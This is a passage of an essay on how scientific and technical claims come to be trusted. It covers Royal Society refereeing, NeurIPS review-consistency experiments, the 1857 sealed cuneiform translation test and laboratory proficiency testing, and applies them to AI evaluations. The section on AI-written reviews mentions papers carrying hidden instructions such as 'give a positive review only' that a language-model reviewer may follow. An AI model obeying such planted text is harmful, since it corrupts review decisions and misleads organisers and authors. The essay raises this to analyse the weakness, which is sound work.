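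Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock tried it first, on a paper by the astronomer George Airy about a slow irregularity in the motions of the Earth and Venus. They disagreed so strongly about Airy's claims and the purpose of a report that they struggled to write one both could sign. The finished report did not reveal this disagreement. The archive's record of the *Referee's report by William Whewell and John William Lubbock*, eleven pages dated 12 January 1832, quotes them calling the paper the first specific improvement in the solar tables by an Englishman since Halley.

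Within about a year, the Society stopped asking referees for joint verdicts and stopped publishing their reports. Referees had been too polite to publish anything but praise, so the system was useless for a mediocre paper. From then on, they wrote separately and in confidence. Ferlier quotes the zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester, who rejected a paper by a man he liked and asked the secretaries to keep his letter private because he did not want to be "the special instrument of pain to him".

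Confidentiality made it easier for referees to be frank, but it hid the most useful part of the process from readers. Readers of the *Transactions* could tell that a paper had been judged good enough to print, but not what the referees had doubted or how carefully they had examined it. In 1871 one rejected author complained of "secret judgements" by secret committees.

According to Baldwin, a referee's job in the 1840s and 1850s was to give a paper a fair hearing and warn the editor of anything that might embarrass the journal. Referees were not trying to establish that the paper was true. They often improved the writing by cutting slack introductions and excessive speculation. By the 1890s the Society was also asking them whether an author could manage with fewer illustrations, to save money. For 125 years the Society used written referees' reports while still printing the notice that it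 gave no opinion.

Referees could also be badly wrong. In 1845 they rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases, and the manuscript stayed in the archive until Lord Rayleigh had it printed in 1892. Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, thought the episode showed a general weakness. He wrote that a learned society "naturally hesitates to admit into its printed records matter of uncertain ...".

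### How refereeing became a mark of good science

Members of the Royal Society were nominally supposed to review the *Transactions*, but Oldenburg controlled it so tightly that people sometimes called him its author. The usual story nevertheless credits him with inventing peer review in 1665. Baldwin traces that story to a 1971 paper by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters. Many researchers still assume that peer review is as old as modern science, according to Retraction Watch's *The surprising (and brief) history of peer review as we know it* (2026).

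Historians still disagree about when peer review began. In *Peer review as conflict*, Yves Gingras (2017) cited the Council's minutes of March 1665 against the idea that Whewell invented it. Baldwin (2017), in a reply printed with the paper, settled for calling Whewell "arguably the inventor of systematic refereeing". *A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022) covers the Society's publishing from 1665 to 2015. Fyfe and Moxham call the early, informal vetting the "pre-history" of peer review.

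Refereeing spread slowly after 1832. The Geological Society and other British societies took it up, and some American ones followed in the early twentieth century, though their editors mainly sent out papers they already doubted. Commercial journals needed to fill an issue every week or month and could not wait for referees. At *Nature*, refereeing became standard only after David Davies became editor in 1973. Baldwin's *In Referees We Trust?* (2026) finds that people at the time did not seem to consider institutions that chose to do without referees less reliable.

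Refereeing surprised even Albert Einstein. In 1936 he and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves did not exist. Physics Today (2017) says that the editor, John Tate, sent back a critical report and asked for a response. Einstein replied that he had not authorised Tate to show the manuscript to specialists, called the comments erroneous and withdrew the paper. The referee had found a real mistake, and Einstein reversed the conclusion before publishing the paper elsewhere.

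In Baldwin's account, public money changed the status of refereeing. US federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and by the 1970s some members of Congress wanted more control over it. They accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, of running a "system protected by a cloak of secrecy", according to Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review*. Representative John Conlan demanded that the NSF publish its referees' full reports and names. The NSF answered that referees would not be candid if it did.

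At hearings in 1975, almost every witness defended review by colleagues as a crucial part of science, and one called it "indispensable". The NSF kept its independence. Americans increasingly used the term "peer review", which implied that only fellow experts were fit to judge. AI developers might like the term for the same reason. By the 1990s few journals anywhere did without peer review, though some had adopted it reluctantly. The editors of *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, complained in 1989 that Americans asked far too much of peer review, but they came to use more referees because they feared losing American authors and readers.

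The historian Alex Csiszar argues that refereeing changed most when the public standing of science was in question, in the 1830s as well as the 1970s (summarised by Harvard's Department of the History of Science in *Peer review*, 2016). In both periods refereeing was a response to political attack, and nobody had yet shown that it was good at finding errors. A British House of Commons committee looked for such proof in 2011 and reported "little solid evidence on its efficacy".

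### The NeurIPS experiments

Some of the best measurements of how consistently referees judge papers come from AI research. Researchers' careers can depend on getting papers into NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the data. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with over five times as many papers, without telling the committees, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

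| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The overall disagreement looks modest because most submissions fail and the committees usually agreed about the failures. In 2014 they both rejected 101 papers. But they both accepted only 22, while 43 more got in with one committee and not the other. So if NeurIPS had run its selection again with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. A committee choosing at random would have turned down about three-quarters of the other's choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.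 (The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put wide error bars on the figure of one half.)

The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence explain the inconsistency by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *e*

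Here *f* is the quality that all the reviewers see in a paper, *b* is how generous or harsh a reviewer tends to be, and *e* is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores and estimated the variance of *f* at 1.28 and that of *e* at 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers.

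They also compared the scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. There was no significant correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but the results suggest that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out strong ones.

The committees were choosing roughly the best quarter of submissions, which is partly a matter of taste, so their disagreements don't show that referees miss half of all errors. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers the committees had disagreed on, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were finally rejected for what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

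The result most relevant to safety is a small one about which papers reviewers flagged for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A developer whose evaluation went before a panel like this could reasonably complain that the verdict depended on who read it.

More agreement would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees accepted papers according to the number of references, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They argue that it may be safer for reviewers' mistakes to vary, since otherwise reviewers would reject the same kind of paper every time. Of the 680 rejected papers Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences, unlike Waterston's theory of gases.

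### AI-written papers and reviews

Submissions to the main AI conferences have grown so much that organisers struggle to find enough qualified reviewers, and both authors and reviewers now use AI. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the official reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). Latona and colleagues found in "The AI review lottery" (2025) that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. A paper's acceptance may therefore depend partly on whether its reviewers happened to use AI.

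Some conferences have officially introduced AI into peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The AAAI conference went further for its 2026 meeting, running what *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) calls the first full-scale live study of AI-generated reviews at a major conference. Senior reviewers read the AI reviews beside the human ones and could use them in their decisions. Participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human reviews, not a substitute. In a survey of reviewers for ICLR 2025, 56% did not support official AI reviews.

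AI reviewers can also be manipulated in ways that human ones cannot. Researchers have begun to study papers with hidden instructions, such as "give a positive review only", which a person would not see but a language model may follow. If one model reviews every paper, its blind spots will affect all of them, which is the kind of consistent error that Cortes and Lawrence warned about. AI developers would face a further problem, because the reviewer would probably be a product of one of the companies under review.

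AI might still help by repeating a paper's analysis, which referees usually don't do. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people alone. Models have improved quickly since then, so this is weak evidence about what they could do now.

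### What a referee can check

Einstein's referee could find the mistake because the whole argument was on the page. A paper that reports a measurement gives the number and describes how the author got it, but the apparatus, the samples and the failed attempts are elsewhere. Referees seldom repeat the experiment, and many do not check even what is in the paper. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, reviewers, who were unpaid volunteers, rated their confidence from 1 to 5. By choosing any of the three lowest ratings, they stated that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Light checking is not new. In 1953 the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin refereed a paper by Francis Crick and James Watson on the structure of DNA for the Royal Society, and Horizons' *Publishing rubbish* calls her report "highly cursory".

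Defenders of peer review can accept much of this. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) argues that peer review is valuable mainly because it increases scientists' own trust in reported findings. A modest version of that claim seems right. Readers of a refereed paper know somebody competent has looked for obvious mistakes, and authors who expect that check have a reason to be careful. The NeurIPS reviewers did find false proofs, and the papers they scored lowest tended to have less influence. Peer review filters out some bad work and improves some of the rest, but it gives only weak evidence that a particular measurement is correct.

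Suppose a frontier developer submitted a paper reporting that its model had solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks. A good referee would ask for the details a rival needs before relying on that score, starting with the number of attempts at each task. The referee might also make the developer delete a claim that the result showed the model was safe. Competitors would find the revised paper much more useful, and the developer could supply most of these details without revealing the test itself. But a referee who saw only the manuscript could not tell whether the true figure was 10% or 40%, or whether the developer had left out a second test with a worse result. Somebody would have to examine the logs or run the test again to find out.

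## What did the sealed cuneiform test of 1857 show?

In the spring of 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London had four scholars separately translate the same Akkadian text and asked a panel to compare the results. Akkadian was the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia, and its scribes wrote in cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped marks pressed into clay. Two of the translators were bitter rivals, and many educated people doubted that any of the four could read the script.

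### Why people doubted the decipherers

Edward Hincks, a clergyman in rural Ireland, and Henry Rawlinson, a soldier and diplomat who had served in Baghdad, had worked out much of the cuneiform system by the early 1850s. They maintained that many signs had several possible sounds, sometimes as many as eight. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved*, one critic used this against Hincks, who had read a group of eight signs as the name Nebuchadnezzar. The critic pointed out that Hincks's own principles allowed 393,216 readings of the same signs. (Eight signs with five sounds each would allow 390,625.) *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007) explains that other sceptics argued the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script.

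Critics also accused decipherers of circular reasoning. William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up Assyrian, described this charge in a letter to the *Journal of Sacred Literature* in October 1855. The charge was that a decipherer guesses the sounds of the signs, uses them to spell out words, guesses what the words mean, and then offers the sensible result as proof that the sounds were right. Talbot quoted a correspondent who compared this to a single equation with two unknowns, which has any number of solutions.

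Rawlinson read a phrase that occurs 58 times in a long inscription at Behistun in Persia as "Darius the king says". A Mr Forster, who had a rival system, took it to describe an engraver striking with a mallet, and another of the journal's correspondents preferred Forster's reading. Odd readings of the script kept appearing for decades. The Centre for the Study of Manuscript Cultures (2026) cites an anonymous writer of 1877 who took the name Nebuchadnezzar for a Russian sentence meaning "There is no other god than the Tsar".

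### How the Society ran the test

The British Museum was about to publish an inscription of some 800 lines on an eight-sided clay prism from the Assyrian city of Ashur. It dated from the reign of King Tiglath-Pileser I, about 1100 BC. Rawlinson was supervising the printed facsimile and preparing the official translation. Talbot obtained an early copy, and on 11 March 1857 he told a fellow collector that he had finished his own translation. Within days he sent it to the Society in a sealed packet.

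The Society's printed record, *Comparative Translations* (1861), includes the note that came with the packet. Talbot reasoned that if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's translation after it appeared, doubters would attribute their agreement to his authority. They could less easily dismiss a translation made beforehand, without contact with him. Talbot also thought the text well suited to a comparison because it changed subject often and was full of names and specific facts, so two people guessing at its meaning would be unlikely to make the same guesses.

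Rawlinson himself moved that the Society's Council carry out the comparison. Julius Oppert, a Hamburg-born scholar working for the French government, attended a meeting on 21 March as a guest and asked to take part. A month later the secretary, Edwin Norris, invited Hincks at Rawlinson's suggestion, according to the Royal Asiatic Society's *Letter from Edwin Norris to Rev. Edward Hincks, 20 April 1857*. All four were to work alone and submit their translations under seal. Norris's letter to Talbot of the same day shows that he also wanted Talbot and Rawlinson to set out their versions in the same way.

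The Society chose six examiners:

- Henry Hart Milman, the dean of St Paul's Cathedral, who took the chair.
- George Grote, a historian of ancient Greece.
- John Gardner Wilkinson, an Egyptologist.
- William Whewell, who had proposed the Royal Society's referees' reports in 1831.
- William Cureton, a specialist in Syriac, which belongs to the same Semitic family of languages as Akkadian.
- H. H. Wilson, a Sanskrit scholar and the Society's president, who had earlier been secretary of the Asiatic Society in Calcutta.

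Whewell had to leave before the comparison began, and Cureton and Wilson could not attend, so Milman, Grote and Wilkinson opened the packets and compared the translations. Cureton was the only examiner who specialised in a Semitic language, but his absence did little harm because the examiners were comparing English texts. Wilson later made his own comparison, paragraph by paragraph.

The translators worked under very unequal conditions. Rawlinson had been studying the inscription since his time in Baghdad, whereas Hincks received his copy on 26 April and had 18 days. Hincks suspected Rawlinson of causing the delay. Hincks translated 28 of the 54 paragraphs into which Wilson divided the text. Oppert translated 21, working from his own imperfect copy of what seemed to be a damaged cylinder. He wrote in English instead of French, which made his version harder to compare with the others.

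The examiners could inspect the seals, but they had to trust that the translators had not discussed the text with each other. Wilkinson wrote that the four had worked in "different and distant places" without communicating. But Oppert was in London, where Rawlinson was attending the Society's Council, and Hincks had written to Talbot to complain about the deadline. Smithsonian magazine gives no sign that any of them discussed the text.

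In June, Norris asked the examiners to let the Society publish their report with the four versions in parallel columns. The Society corrected clerical errors but otherwise printed the translations as they had arrived. It knew that the translators might have removed some differences if allowed to reconsider, but letting them do so would have defeated the purpose of the test. It also left out their explanatory notes and transcriptions into Roman letters, so readers could see where the translators differed but often could not see why.

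### What the examiners found

Milman and Grote reported "very remarkable" coincidences in the general sense and the wording. All the translators thought the inscription recorded the king's campaigns and the temples he had built. Rawlinson had already announced this, so their agreement on it is weak evidence, but they also agreed on many details he had not announced. In one passage, for example, all four described the king marching against a land that owed tribute to the god Ashur. Wilson compared the versions by Rawlinson and Talbot, the only two who covered the whole text, and called just one paragraph "quite different".

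| | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land that withheld tribute | Comukha | Kummikhi | Qummukh | Dummukh |
| Years that a temple lay neglected | 641 | 641 | 641 | 641 |
| Animals the king hunted | wild buffaloes | *amsi* (left in Akkadian) | wild elephants | did not translate |
| God named beside Anu | Vul | Yem | Iv | Ao |
| The king's grandfather | Mutaggil-Nabu | Munitsi-Nebo | did not translate | Mutakkil-Nabu |

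The most striking result came from a list of 39 countries, which every translator except Hincks attempted. Most of the names were the same or nearly so. All three translators wrote Elama, Kisra and Kindari, for example, but Rawlinson had Huzula where Oppert had Ubatu. Wilson considered only two or three of the 39 names to be really different.

The translators also agreed on most of the numbers, though in one district, for example, Rawlinson counted 27 cities and Talbot counted 25. This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Wilkinson noted that the scribes wrote numbers with special signs instead of spelling them out, so a translator could get every number right without knowing how to pronounce a single word. Scholars also had separate evidence for the numerals from a tablet Rawlinson had found, which listed the squares of the numbers from 1 to 60. A wrong reading of the numerals would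 not have produced a table of squares.

The disagreements were mostly about vocabulary. The king had killed some large animals and captured others alive, but the translators could not agree on what they were. Hincks correctly identified them as elephants, which is what *amsi* means. He probably misread the curse at the end of the text, taking a list of ways to damage the tablets for a list of punishments. In the paragraph where Wilson called the translations quite different, Rawlinson had the king hunting on foot and by chariot, while Talbot had him capturing a city that had not paid its tribute. Hincks also mentioned unpaid tribute. Wilson suspected that the hunting scenes that followed had influenced Rawlinson.

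Rawlinson had marked that paragraph as very difficult. Milman and Grote found that where the versions differed greatly, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful. The translators evidently had some idea of what they did not know, which is a reason to trust them more on the passages they were sure of.

### What the examiners certified

In their joint report, Milman and Grote certified only that the translations agreed closely. They pronounced "no judgment whatever" on how the decipherers had matched signs to sounds, and left the public and students of language to decide whether the agreement proved the system valid.

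Wilkinson and Wilson were more confident in their separate statements. Wilkinson thought the agreement came from "a sound principle" rather than "arbitrary hypothesis". Wilson wrote that the experiment established "almost definitively" that the decipherers had the right values for the signs, but he thought much work remained on the meanings of words.

Other people soon dropped the qualifications. *The Athenaeum*, a literary magazine, declared that the test ought to settle the question for good. Later accounts also overstate the verdict. Torres Torres writes that the Society officially accepted the decipherment on 29 May 1857, the date of the joint report, and the British Library's *The talented Mr Fox Talbot Part 4* (2014) says the panel concluded that the decipherment was valid, which Milman and Grote had taken care not to say.

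### Why agreement was not enough

The test's main weakness, which Wilson himself saw, was that the translators had already learned from each other, although the seals stopped them from copying each other's translations. After praising the list of countries, he added that the agreement arose "no doubt, in part at least" because the translators had adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed earlier. Lion and Michel observe that the decipherers had worked closely together for years and shared their results.

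If a place name has three signs, each with five possible sounds, two people who choose at random will produce the same name once in 125 tries (5 × 5 × 5), so if they match on name after name, they are not guessing. But if both use the same table, with one sound for each sign, they will match every time, even if the table is wrong. Their agreement then shows only that they applied the table consistently. Four followers of the writer who found the Tsar in Nebuchadnezzar's name might also have agreed if they had translated the prism under seal.

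The translators of 1857 were somewhere between these extremes. They shared many sign values, but a sign could have several, so they still had to choose, and they usually chose alike. Their agreement is a good answer to the critic with his 393,216 readings because it shows that context narrowed the choice in practice, though it does not show that the shared values were correct.

The translations of the prism include a shared mistake. The three translators who gave the name of the king's grandfather all ended it with the god Nabu, or Nebo. Smithsonian magazine quotes another inscription of the same king in which modern scholars read the name as Mutakkil-Nusku, after a different god. An examiner who compared only the three versions would have counted their agreement in their favour. Four translators also misread the name of the god beside Anu, which scholars now read as Adad, but each gave a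 different name, so an examiner could see that there was a problem.

Hincks and Rawlinson, whose versions agreed most closely, were also less independent than the examiners supposed. When Hincks left a temporary post at the British Museum in 1854, he left behind two notebooks of translations. A curator sent Rawlinson a twelve-page extract without Hincks's permission. Nobody knows what use Rawlinson made of it. Talbot confirmed the story to Hincks only in the late spring of 1857.

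### Why the decipherment held up

The case for the decipherment also rested on inscriptions that the Persian kings Darius and Xerxes had put up in three languages, one of them Akkadian. Scholars had already deciphered the Old Persian text, and *The discovery and decipherment of the trilingual cuneiform inscriptions* (Booth, 1902) describes how they then used it as a key to the others. Hincks had found the approximate sounds of more than a hundred Akkadian signs by matching the names of kings in the Old Persian and Akkadian versions. The shared table of sign values therefore came partly from evidence outside Akkadian, which answers the sceptics' complaint that the decipherment was circular.

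Talbot had already used these inscriptions for a test of his own. In his letter of 1855 he reported translating the Akkadian part of one without looking at Rawlinson's published translation of the Persian part. He could not read Old Persian. When he compared the two, they agreed almost perfectly. This was better evidence than the test of 1857 in one important respect, because Talbot was checking his work against a text in another language and not against a colleague's reading of the same signs. (Another of his checks was much weaker. He looked in an inscription for Nebuchadnezzar's boast of having finished a building in fifteen days, and found it, but he had already heard Rawlinson say in a lecture that it was there.)

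Nobody had watched Talbot do it, however, so readers had to take his word that he had not looked. The Society's test had witnesses, and anyone who could read English could follow the result. That may be why the 1857 test was the one that, as Brusius writes in *William Henry Fox Talbot*, "led to widespread acceptance" that people could read cuneiform. A stronger design would have combined the two methods, using sealed translations of an Akkadian text whose Persian counterpart only the examiners had seen.

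Further evidence came from Assyrian tablets that taught apprentice scribes how to pronounce the signs. Scholars then used the system to read thousands of texts that had played no part in the decipherment. In the early 1870s, George Smith read a story of a great flood, with a boat and a dove, on a tablet from Nineveh. In 1902, Booth wrote that scholars understood Assyrian and Babylonian almost as well as any other ancient language. They had corrected many details by then. Oppert published a revised translation of the prism in 1865, and Talbot was still revising his work when he died in 1877.

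### What a blind comparison between rivals needs

The Society improvised its test in about two months. Rivals who wanted to repeat it on another subject would need to keep its best features and repair the rest:

- Everyone works on the same new material, for the same length of time, and reports in the same form.
- The organiser has no stake in the result. Rawlinson was a contestant, yet he supervised the facsimile and proposed the motion to hold the test.
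- Participants seal their answers before they see anyone else's, and mark the ones they are unsure of.
- They declare which methods and assumptions they share. If possible, somebody who does not share them also takes part. A sealed translation by Forster would have shown how far a rival system diverged.
- The examiners know the right answer to at least some of the questions, from evidence that the participants have not seen.
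- The examiners decide in advance how much agreement will count as success. Nobody did this in 1857. Wilkinson judged the translations as close as four independent versions of an Egyptian inscription would be, but he had no such versions to compare.
- The organiser publishes every answer unrevised, along with the reasoning behind it, and says exactly what the examiners have certified.

The rivals must also want the test, as all four translators did. Hebrew Union College's *Race to the Bottom* reports that Talbot proposed it, Rawlinson supported it, Oppert asked to join, and Hincks accepted eagerly. They were competing for credit, but sceptics doubted all of them, so each stood to gain if the others' translations matched his own. Laboratories in modern interlaboratory comparisons often have a similar common interest, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. But an AI developer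 can gain customers when a competitor does badly on a safety evaluation, whereas Rawlinson could not have proved his own ability to read Akkadian by discrediting Hincks.

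## How do laboratories show that their measurements agree?

The examiners of 1857 had no correct translation to check the four they received against, but people who measured physical quantities could make a standard, keep it in a known place and compare other instruments with it. Two Victorian scientific bodies did this and certified the results.

### The British Association's ohm

Telegraph engineers measured a cable's electrical resistance to judge the quality of its wire and to find faults after it was laid, but they had no common unit. According to the IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, the British used miles of copper wire, the French kilometres of iron wire and the Germans miles of iron wire, so a figure from one country meant little in another.

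In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical standards at the suggestion of the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Its secretary was the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, and James Clerk Maxwell was a member. Grant and Thompson's *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* describes the candidates the committee considered for a standard of resistance, which included lengths of wire and a column of mercury. The mercury column, which Werner von Siemens had proposed in 1860, was one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, and any laboratory could make its own.

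The committee preferred the German physicist Wilhelm Weber's system, which defined resistance through force and motion and did not depend on any particular object. In this system, resistance has the units of speed. The basic unit was far too small for telegraph work, so the committee multiplied it by ten million.

The committee still needed an object with that resistance. Thomson designed an apparatus in which a coil of wire spun around a small hanging magnet. The Earth's magnetism produced a current in the moving coil, and the current pushed the magnet aside by an amount that depended on the coil's resistance, dimensions and speed. Jenkin turned the coil while Maxwell took the readings. In February 1865 the committee issued its official standards, and Jenkin announced that anyone could buy a boxed copy for £2 10s.

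Each coil came with a promise that it matched the committee's standard, and a buyer with good instruments could check this by comparing two coils. The committee also believed that the standard's resistance was ten million metres per second, which hardly anyone could check. In the early 1880s Lord Rayleigh and his colleagues in Cambridge repeated the measurement and found the unit about 1.3% too small. Laboratories could have compared their copies and found perfect agreement without detecting this error, because every faithful copy shared it.

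The original coils also changed with age. Later coils came with narrower claims. The Whipple Museum in Cambridge has one marked "1 LEGAL OHM / AT 16 C", because a wire's resistance varies with temperature. Another from about 1892, the Science Museum Group's *Standard resistance, one Board of Trade ohm, by Elliott Bros., London*, has its own calibration number from the Cavendish Laboratory, which links it to a specific comparison.

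### Kew's certificates

Kew Observatory, at Richmond near London, tested other people's instruments for a fee. The British Association took over the observatory in 1842. Scott, in *The History of the Kew Observatory*, dates the start of this testing to 1851, when the observatory bought a standard thermometer by the French physicist Regnault and could check British makers' thermometers against it. In 1871 the Association handed the observatory to the Royal Society. A committee appointed by the Society was then passing and rejecting thousands of instruments, although the Society still printed its notice that it never gave an opinion as a body.

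The Kew Committee reported that staff at the observatory tested 9,054 clinical thermometers in the year to October 1886 and rejected 67. The observatory also supplied tables of corrections, so a thermometer that read half a degree high could still be useful if its owner knew the error.

The tests for watches were harder. For a class A certificate, a watch spent 45 days on trial, upright, on each side, face up and face down, and then in a refrigerator at 40°F and an oven at 85°F. Of the 490 watches that arrived that year, 436 were candidates for class A, but 224 got it, and 148 got no certificate. The observatory gave each class A watch a mark out of 100, with 40 for keeping the same rate from day to day, 40 for keeping it in every position and 20 for keeping it in heat and cold. The highest mark that year was 86.7.

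Ships' chronometers had a separate trial of 35 days at temperatures from 55°F to 85°F. To pass, a chronometer had to meet three conditions:

- Its daily rate could not differ from its average for that stage of the trial by more than one second, taking the mean of the differences.
- A change of one degree Fahrenheit could not alter its mean daily rate by more than a sixth of a second.
- It could not gain or lose more than five seconds a day on average in any stage.

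The certificate therefore showed only that this chronometer had kept within published limits on those days and at those temperatures, not that it would do so on the next voyage. The committee also had to choose which temperatures to test. It considered the range ample for ordinary conditions at sea and noted that no maker had objected, but temperature records from ships would have been stronger evidence.

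Makers and dealers paid Kew Observatory to test their watches, and had sent in 818 of the 834 tested since the scheme began. Fees from all kinds of testing came to about £1,072 in 1886, equal to four-fifths of the observatory's salary bill. AI evaluators depend in a similar way on the companies they test. Kew still refused a certificate to three watches in ten, helped by numerical pass marks that were the same for everyone and by a committee whose members were unpaid. Makers also risked little by submitting a watch, because the annual report printed details of the twenty best but gave only the total number of failures.

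### How proficiency testing works

Kew's customers had to trust Kew, because an error in its standard thermometer would have made all its thermometer certificates wrong. Modern laboratories reduce this risk through interlaboratory comparison, in which several of them measure the same thing separately. A comparison meant to find out how well each laboratory performs is called proficiency testing.

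Suppose several laboratories measure lead in drinking water. An organiser prepares a large batch of water, checks that the bottles are alike and that their contents will not change in the post, and sends one to each laboratory. Each laboratory measures the lead by its usual method and reports a figure and its estimated uncertainty by a deadline, before seeing any other laboratory's results. The organiser then compares each figure with an assigned value. It usually gives each laboratory its score in confidence and publishes all the scores under code numbers. A laboratory that does badly must find the cause, and may lose its accreditation if it does badly repeatedly.

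The assigned value can come from the amount of lead the organiser added, from a specialist laboratory with a better method, or from the average of the participants' own answers. The average is often the cheapest option, but it has the same weakness as the test of 1857. If most of the participants share a mistake, a laboratory that avoids it gets a bad score.

### When do two results disagree?

Two careful laboratories will seldom get exactly the same number, so they need a rule for how large a difference matters. A common one divides the difference by the combined uncertainty:

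E = |a − b| / √(U_a² + U_b²)

Here *a* and *b* are the two results, and U_a and U_b are their uncertainties. Each U is twice the standard error, which is the typical amount by which a result would vary by chance if the laboratory repeated the measurement. An E above 1 signals disagreement. If the laboratories are measuring the same thing and have estimated their uncertainties correctly, E will exceed 1 by chance only about one time in twenty.

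The same rule can apply to AI evaluations. Suppose two laboratories test a model on separate sets of 400 hacking tasks drawn from the same large pool. One reports a success rate of 62% and the other 54%. The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 2.4 percentage points for the first laboratory and 2.5 for the second. Doubling the standard errors gives uncertainties of about 4.9 and 5.0 points. So E = 8 / √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 1.15, which is above 1, so their results disagree.

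With only 100 tasks each, the same two success rates give an E of about 0.57, because the gap is still eight points but the uncertainties have doubled. Reporting this as agreement would be a mistake, because the data are compatible with a true difference of 20 points. A laboratory that overstates its uncertainty can also appear to agree with almost any other, so an organiser has to check the uncertainties as well as the results.

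The calculation changes if both laboratories use the same tasks. In the first example, some of the chance variation arose because one laboratory might have drawn an easier set. Using identical tasks removes that variation, and the comparison then depends on the tasks on which the laboratories got different outcomes. Suppose that, out of 400 shared tasks, the model solved 40 only in the first laboratory and 8 only in the second. The rates are still 62% and 54%, but the standard error of the difference is now about 1.7 points. Dividing the eight-point gap by twice the standard error gives 2.37.

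| Tasks per laboratory | E, separate tasks | E, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.15 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 1.19 |

The second row assumes the same proportions, with 10 tasks solved only in the first laboratory and 2 only in the second. By using the same tasks, the laboratories can detect a disagreement that they would have missed with 100 separate tasks. However, the conclusion then applies only to those tasks, and any contamination would affect both laboratories alike.

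None of these figures shows which laboratory is right or why their results differ. The standard errors cover only random sampling variation, so two laboratories that allowed different numbers of attempts could get a very large E even if both followed their stated procedures exactly.

### The International Network's joint tests

Governments were among the first to try to compare AI evaluations in this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

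The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot for the Network's launch. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given text. Anyone could download the model, so it could serve as the common sample, like the bottles of water. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results.

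In early 2025 Singapore led a second exercise with eight other members. They tested whether the safeguards of two downloadable models held up outside English, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and by type of harm. Human reviewers' assessments of the answers also sometimes differed from the scores given by an AI model.

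The third exercise, in the summer of 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods and did not set out to rank the models. That was sensible at this stage, but it meant the exercises did not give each institute the public competence score that a mature proficiency scheme could.

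The Network's members have since written down much of what they agree on. In July 2026 they completed a guide for third-party evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers several reasons why two laboratories can get different scores from what is supposedly the same model:

- The companies that host a model may run it differently. One may use a compressed copy or let the model read less text at a time.
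- Sampling settings such as temperature control how much randomness goes into the model's answers. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary with the way the host groups requests together.
- A reasoning model usually does better when it is allowed to reason for longer, at greater cost.
- Laboratories may combine repeated attempts differently. One may count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, another only if most do, and a third may take the average.
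- One laboratory may leave the safeguards on while another turns them off or tries to get round them.
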